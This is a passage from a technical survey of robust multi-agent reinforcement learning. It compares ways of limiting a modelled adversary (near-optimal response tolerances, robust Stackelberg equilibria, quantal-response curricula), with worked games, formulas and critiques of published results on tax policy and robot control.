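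GOAT's limit on the adversary is better suited to human partners, who make mistakes that the best-response constraint would exclude. But which conventions count as plausible depends on the recorded games. If every recorded cook walks clockwise, the adversary may never find one who walks counterclockwise. The best-response constraint needs no recordings, since it depends only on the game's rewards and the policies available to the players.

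The limits also differ in how easily researchers can check them. GOAT's limit holds by construction because every partner comes from the decoder. To check BATPAL's, researchers only need to run some games with the reference team and average the scores. In a large game, however, they can rarely confirm that a policy is a best response.

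## Adversaries limited to near-optimal responses

BATPAL measures an adversary by the harm it does to a fixed reference team. Another approach allows the other players any response to the trained agent's actual policy that is close to optimal for them, and prepares the agent for the response that is worst for it.

Zhao, Trott and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Play General-Sum Games Against Multiple Boundedly Rational Agents*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2023, explain the idea with Samuelson's game. The first number in each cell is the trained agent's reward:

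| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 100, 100 | 50, 99 |
| **B** | 99, 100 | 99, 99 |

The other player always gets one point more from L than from R. If the other player is certain to choose L, the agent should play T. But if the agent plays T and the other player gives up one point by playing R, the agent loses 50. An agent that allows for the other player falling one point short of its best response plays B and always gets 99. L strictly dominates R, so the best-response constraint excludes R, and an agent trained under it would still play T.

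### Several players and their equilibria

Zhao and colleagues call the trained agent the principal. It might be a government that sets taxes, with the taxpayers as the other players. The principal commits to a policy $\pi$ and the others then play among themselves. If $\sigma$ is their joint policy, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\min_{\sigma\in X_\epsilon(\pi)}U(\pi,\sigma).$$

The class $X_\epsilon(\pi)$ depends on the principal's policy, whereas the class under the best-response constraint stays the same throughout training.

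With several other players, the best choice for one depends on what the rest do, so Zhao and colleagues use an equilibrium condition. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, the players may coordinate through a shared signal, and none would gain by deciding beforehand to ignore it and always take one fixed action. The class $X_\epsilon(\pi)$ allows a gain of up to $\epsilon$:

$$U_i(\pi,\sigma)+\epsilon\ge U_i(\pi,a_i,\sigma_{-i})\quad\text{for every player }i\text{ and action }a_i.$$

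With only one other player, this means that its policy must come within $\epsilon$ of a best response.

The tolerance covers players who optimise poorly and players whose rewards differ from what the principal assumed. Suppose the principal thinks two jobs are worth 10 and 12 to a worker, when both are worth 11. A worker who takes the first job seems to give up 2 points, although each estimate is wrong by only 1. The allowance for reward errors must therefore be twice the largest error. Zhao and colleagues' formula doubles the allowance for poor optimisation instead, so they seem to have swapped the two factors.

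### Finding a harmful equilibrium

Ordinary multi-agent learning may find an equilibrium, but not necessarily one that is bad for the principal. Searching through every equilibrium is impractical because ten players with five actions each already have almost ten million joint actions. Zhao and colleagues cite a proof that in some games, finding an equilibrium even slightly worse for the principal than its best one is NP-hard, which means no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case.

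They get around this in smooth games. Let $c_i$ be player $i$'s cost and $C$ the total cost. A game is $(\lambda,\mu)$-smooth if, for any two joint policies $x$ and $x^*$,

$$\sum_i c_i(x_i^*,x_{-i})\le\lambda C(x^*)+\mu C(x).$$

The left side is the sum of the costs each player would incur by switching alone to its part of $x^*$. In an equilibrium $x$, no player gains by switching, so $C(x)$ is no larger than the left side. Rearranging gives $C(x)\le\rho\,C(x^*)$, where $\rho=\lambda/(1-\mu)$. The total cost of every equilibrium is therefore at most $\rho$ times the lowest possible total cost.

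Zhao and colleagues use this property to search for harmful play. They give each player an artificial objective that rewards hurting the principal and penalises giving up too much of the player's own reward. The players then use no-regret learning, in which each repeatedly adjusts its play until, on average, no fixed action would have done much better. The algorithm raises the penalties for players who still give up too much, repeats the learning and averages the results. An outer search adjusts how much harm to aim for.

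If $D$ measures harm to the principal on a positive scale, the resulting approximate equilibrium $\hat x$ satisfies

$$D(\hat x)\ge\frac1\rho\max_{x}D(x)-\epsilon,$$

where the maximum is over exact equilibria. Here, $\rho$ depends on the smoothness of both the original game and a version in which everyone tries to hurt the principal. In linear congestion games, where the delay on each road grows in proportion to its traffic, $1/\rho$ is 0.4. If the algorithm finds 4 points of harm, no exact equilibrium causes more than about 10. An ordinary trained attack gives no such upper limit.

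No-regret learning doesn't scale to large games, so the practical version uses PPO, which loses this guarantee. Each player trains on

$$\frac{w_iU_i-U}{1+w_i},$$

so a high weight $w_i$ makes it care about its own reward and a low weight makes it care about hurting the principal. The weight needs to rise when the player gives up more than the tolerance allows. The published update has the opposite sign, probably by mistake. In a two-player grid game, larger tolerances lowered the principal's reward and increased what the players gave up, as intended. Fixed weights failed to reach some of the same equilibria.

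### The tax experiment

Zhao and colleagues tested the method in the AI Economist, a simulated economy in which four taxpayers gather resources, trade and earn income on a 25-by-25 grid. The principal sets taxes to maximise social welfare, defined as total income multiplied by a measure of equality. The taxpayers maximise the value of their after-tax wealth minus the effort of working. The parameter $\eta$ sets their aversion to risk.

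During training, $\eta$ was 0.23. The researchers then tested the policies with taxpayers who had other values of $\eta$, or who had trained with a larger entropy bonus and therefore behaved more randomly. The table shows average welfare:

| Tax policy | Training setting | $\eta=0.11$ | $\eta=0.19$ | $\eta=0.27$ | Entropy bonus 0.25 | Entropy bonus 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No taxes | 326 | 527 | 427 | 162 | 248 | 112 |
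| Saez formula | 381 | 597 | 487 | 189 | 265 | 127 |
| Ordinary learning | 386 | 628 | 515 | 123 | 267 | 129 |
| Robust learning | 375 | 646 | 514 | 164 | 266 | 131 |

The Saez formula, from economics, estimates the best tax rates from how taxpayers respond. Zhao and colleagues report a welfare gain of up to 15 per cent, the same as the improvement over no taxes in the training setting. With unfamiliar taxpayers, the gain ranges from 1 to 23 per cent.

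The comparison with ordinary learning is less impressive. The two policies score within 3 per cent of each other in every column except $\eta=0.27$, where robust learning scores a third higher. But Zhao and colleagues also used that setting to choose the tolerance and the nine best of their 15 robust models. For every method, they then dropped the six worst of nine evaluation runs. Their claim that robust learning comes within a standard error of the best policy for every type of taxpayer is wrong. At $\eta=0.27$, for example, it scores 164 with an error of 9, while the Saez formula scores 189 with an error of 1.

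Even so, the experiment shows why robustness matters. A policy trained for taxpayers with $\eta=0.11$ scored 683 with them but 253 in the original setting, which is lower than the score without taxes.

The evidence is stronger in a random matrix game with a principal and three other players. With ordinary learning, the principal averaged 104 points with the original players and −232 with players who also wanted to lower its reward. With robust learning, it averaged 221 with the original players and −53 with the hostile ones. A principal trained directly against the hostile players scored slightly higher against them, at −47, but only 131 with the original players. Each score is the average of the best ten of 20 runs for that method.

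### Robust Stackelberg equilibrium

With one other player, the problem becomes a Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a policy and a follower observes it before responding. The usual solution, the strong Stackelberg equilibrium, assumes that the follower responds optimally and breaks ties in the leader's favour. Gan, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Stackelberg Equilibria*, let the follower choose any action within $\delta$ of optimal:

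$$\mathrm{BR}_\delta(\pi)=\left\{a:\;U_2(\pi,a)>\max_{a'}U_2(\pi,a')-\delta\right\}.$$

The leader chooses $\pi$ to maximise its lowest return over these actions. The strict inequality matters because there might be no best policy if a shortfall of exactly $\delta$ were also allowed. The leader might then want to get as close as possible to some policy without reaching it. Gan and colleagues prove that, with the strict inequality, every finite game has an equilibrium for every positive $\delta$.

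The leader's guaranteed return $v(\delta)$ never rises as the tolerance grows. It starts at or below the strong Stackelberg value $v_S$ and never falls below the minimax guarantee. How quickly it falls depends on the inducibility gap $\Delta$, the largest margin by which the leader can make any chosen follower action better than all the others. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and $\delta<\Delta$, then

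$$v(\delta)\ge v_S-\frac{\delta}{\Delta}.$$

To prove this, Gan and colleagues start from the leader's strong Stackelberg policy. With probability $\delta/\Delta$, the leader instead plays a policy that makes the desired response better than every alternative by $\Delta$. Under this mixture, the desired response is at least $\delta$ better than any other, so no other action is admissible. If $\delta=0.05$ and $\Delta=0.5$, the change lowers the leader's payoff by at most 0.1.

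Computing the best policy is NP-hard, and so is finding one within $1/(2n)$ of the best value, where $n$ is the number of follower actions. One exact method considers every set of near-optimal responses, and the number of sets doubles with each additional follower action. Simpler policies can be poor substitutes. In one of Gan and colleagues' examples, the strong Stackelberg policy and the minimax policy both fall at least 0.25 short of the best value.

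In almost all games, according to *Pure or Unstable* (2026), if the leader's optimal policy mixes actions, a follower who makes a tiny sacrifice can do the leader much more harm. *Stackelberg Games with a Robust Leader* (2026) studies a related risk, in which several followers play an exact equilibrium but the leader doesn't know which one and plans for the worst one.

### What the tolerance does in a cooperative game

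Take the A/B game, where C earns both players 1 with A, D earns 1 with B, and E costs both a point. If the trained agent always plays A, the adversary's actions fall short of the best response by 0 for C, 1 for D and 2 for E. The tolerance therefore admits:

| Tolerance $\delta$ | Admissible actions | Worst return for A |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | C | 1 |
| Above 1, up to 2 | C and D | 0 |
| Above 2 | C, D and E | −1 |

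If a shortfall of exactly $\delta$ were allowed, D would enter at $\delta = 1$ and E at $\delta = 2$. As $\delta$ grows, the adversary changes from a fully helpful partner into a minimax adversary.

The agent can also choose its policy based on the tolerance $\delta$. Up to $\delta=1$, always playing A guarantees 1. Between 1 and 1.5, the best choice is to play A and B equally, which guarantees 0.5, as under the best-response constraint. Between 1.5 and 2, equal mixing would make E admissible, but the agent can exclude E by playing A with probability $\delta-1$, which guarantees $2-\delta$. Above 2, E is admissible whatever the agent plays.

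This resemblance to the best-response constraint disappears if the adversary can randomise, as it can in Zhao and colleagues' equilibria. Against A, an adversary that plays C three quarters of the time and E one quarter earns 0.5, a shortfall of only 0.5, so a small tolerance now allows a little sabotage.

The problem is general in common-payoff games. Because the players share their return, an adversary within $\delta$ of optimal costs the trained agent at most $\delta$. By mixing its best and worst responses, it can cost the agent that much, unless its worst response does less harm. If $U^*$ is the highest return any team can achieve, the best possible guarantee is therefore

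$$\max\left\{U^*-\delta,\;\max_\pi W_\Pi(\pi)\right\}.$$

An optimal team policy achieves the first term, and a minimax policy achieves the second. The agent gains nothing from learning a second convention, whatever the tolerance. In the A/B game, always playing A guarantees $1-\delta$, down to a floor of −1, while mixing A and B equally guarantees only $0.5-\delta$.

The same problem would arise in the Cramped Room. A self-play agent lost about 235 points when paired with the counterclockwise cook, so a tolerance large enough to admit this cook would also admit one who blocks the plates for nearly the whole game. The best-response constraint, by contrast, admits D and excludes E however badly D does with A.

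Near-optimality has two other advantages. It allows small mistakes that the best-response constraint excludes, and it rules out saboteurs that satisfy that constraint only because they are best responses to a useless or disastrous hypothetical partner. Sabotage is still allowed if the trained agent itself makes every response equally good.

Like the best-response constraint, the tolerance changes nothing in a zero-sum game. It is most useful in mixed-motive games such as Samuelson's, where one player can greatly reduce the other's payoff by giving up a little of its own.

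One could combine the two conditions by requiring the adversary to be within $\delta$ of optimal with at least one hypothetical partner. In the A/B game, C and D would qualify for any $\delta$. E falls at least 1.5 points short with every partner, so as a pure action it would qualify only if $\delta$ were above 1.5. In Samuelson's game, R would qualify once $\delta$ exceeded 1. An adversary that randomises could still sabotage slightly, but it could also follow another convention.

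*Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games* (2026) uses specific hypothetical partners instead. It starts with a simple level-0 policy and trains each higher-level adversary as a best response to the other player's policy one level below. If training succeeds, every adversary above level 0 satisfies the best-response constraint. The trained agent has a response prepared for each adversary and must work out which to use during play.

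### An adversary that gradually becomes rational

Another method limits the adversary only for part of training. In *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning via Bounded Rationality Curricula*, Reddi, Tölle and colleagues (2023) study simulated robots that must move while an adversary pushes them. In the standard method, RARL, the adversary tries to do as much harm as possible from the start, which can stop the robot from learning. Their method, QARL, starts with an adversary that acts more randomly.

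It relies on quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better actions more often but sometimes choose worse ones. In a one-step zero-sum game, the adversary's probabilities are

$$\sigma(a)\propto\exp\left(-\frac{U(\pi,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

The temperature $\alpha$ controls how random it is. If the trained agent always shows rock in rock-paper-scissors, for example, the adversary plays:

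| Temperature | Paper | Rock | Scissors | Agent's return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 33% | 30% | −0.07 |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | −0.58 |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | almost 0% | almost 0% | −1.00 |

The δ condition allows or forbids each action, whereas this rule gives every action some probability.

QARL adjusts the temperature automatically:

1. Draw several temperatures from a probability distribution.
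2. Train the adversary at these temperatures while the robot's policy stays fixed.
3. Train the robot while the adversary's policy stays fixed.
4. Shift the distribution towards lower temperatures, as long as the robot's estimated return stays above a threshold.

A separate limit keeps each shift small. In ablations, shifts that were too small left the adversary not rational enough at the end of training, while large shifts changed its behaviour faster than the robot could adapt. The target temperature is close to zero, so QARL has the same worst-case target as minimax training and differs only in how training reaches it.

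Reddi and colleagues compared the methods on 15 simulated control tasks. To measure performance, they froze each trained robot and trained a new adversary against it. They measured robustness by changing properties such as mass and friction, without an adversary. The table shows improvements over SAC, the underlying learning algorithm trained without an adversary:

| Method | Performance | Robustness |
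|---|---|---|
| QARL | +4.2% | +48.7% |
| RARL | −5.7% | +10.1% |
| MixedNE-LD, which adds noise to learning | −16.6% | +20.0% |
| CAT, which raises the adversary's force on a fixed schedule | −18.0% | +11.7% |
| Automatic force curriculum | −14.7% | −3.3% |

The automatic force curriculum starts with a weak adversary and uses the same kind of schedule as QARL. Its poor results suggest that QARL's advantage comes from limiting the adversary's rationality and not just from starting with a weak one. But QARL's gain against newly trained adversaries is small, and most of its benefit appears when the physical conditions change. In a separate maze test, a four-legged robot trained with QARL learned to anchor one leg against the wind and could withstand winds four times as strong as in training.

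*Dynamic Obstacle Avoidance with Bounded Rationality Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Alvarez, Reddi and D'Eramo, 2025) applied the method to a simulated four-legged robot avoiding a moving obstacle. In rooms with two extra static obstacles, robots trained this way scored 0.39 for robustness, compared with 0.13 for RARL and 0 for robots trained with static or randomly moving obstacles. The paper prints these scores as percentages, but they are probably fractions, which would make them 39 and 13 per cent.

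*Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) combines some randomness in the players' responses with risk aversion. The randomness makes the equilibrium unique and learning more stable, because a small change in payoffs no longer causes a sudden switch between actions.

Gradually lowering the temperature wouldn't prevent sabotage in a cooperative game. If the trained agent plays A in the A/B game, its returns with C, D and E are 1, 0 and −1, the same three numbers as in the rock-paper-scissors example. An adversary that minimises the agent's return therefore plays E two thirds of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at 0.1.
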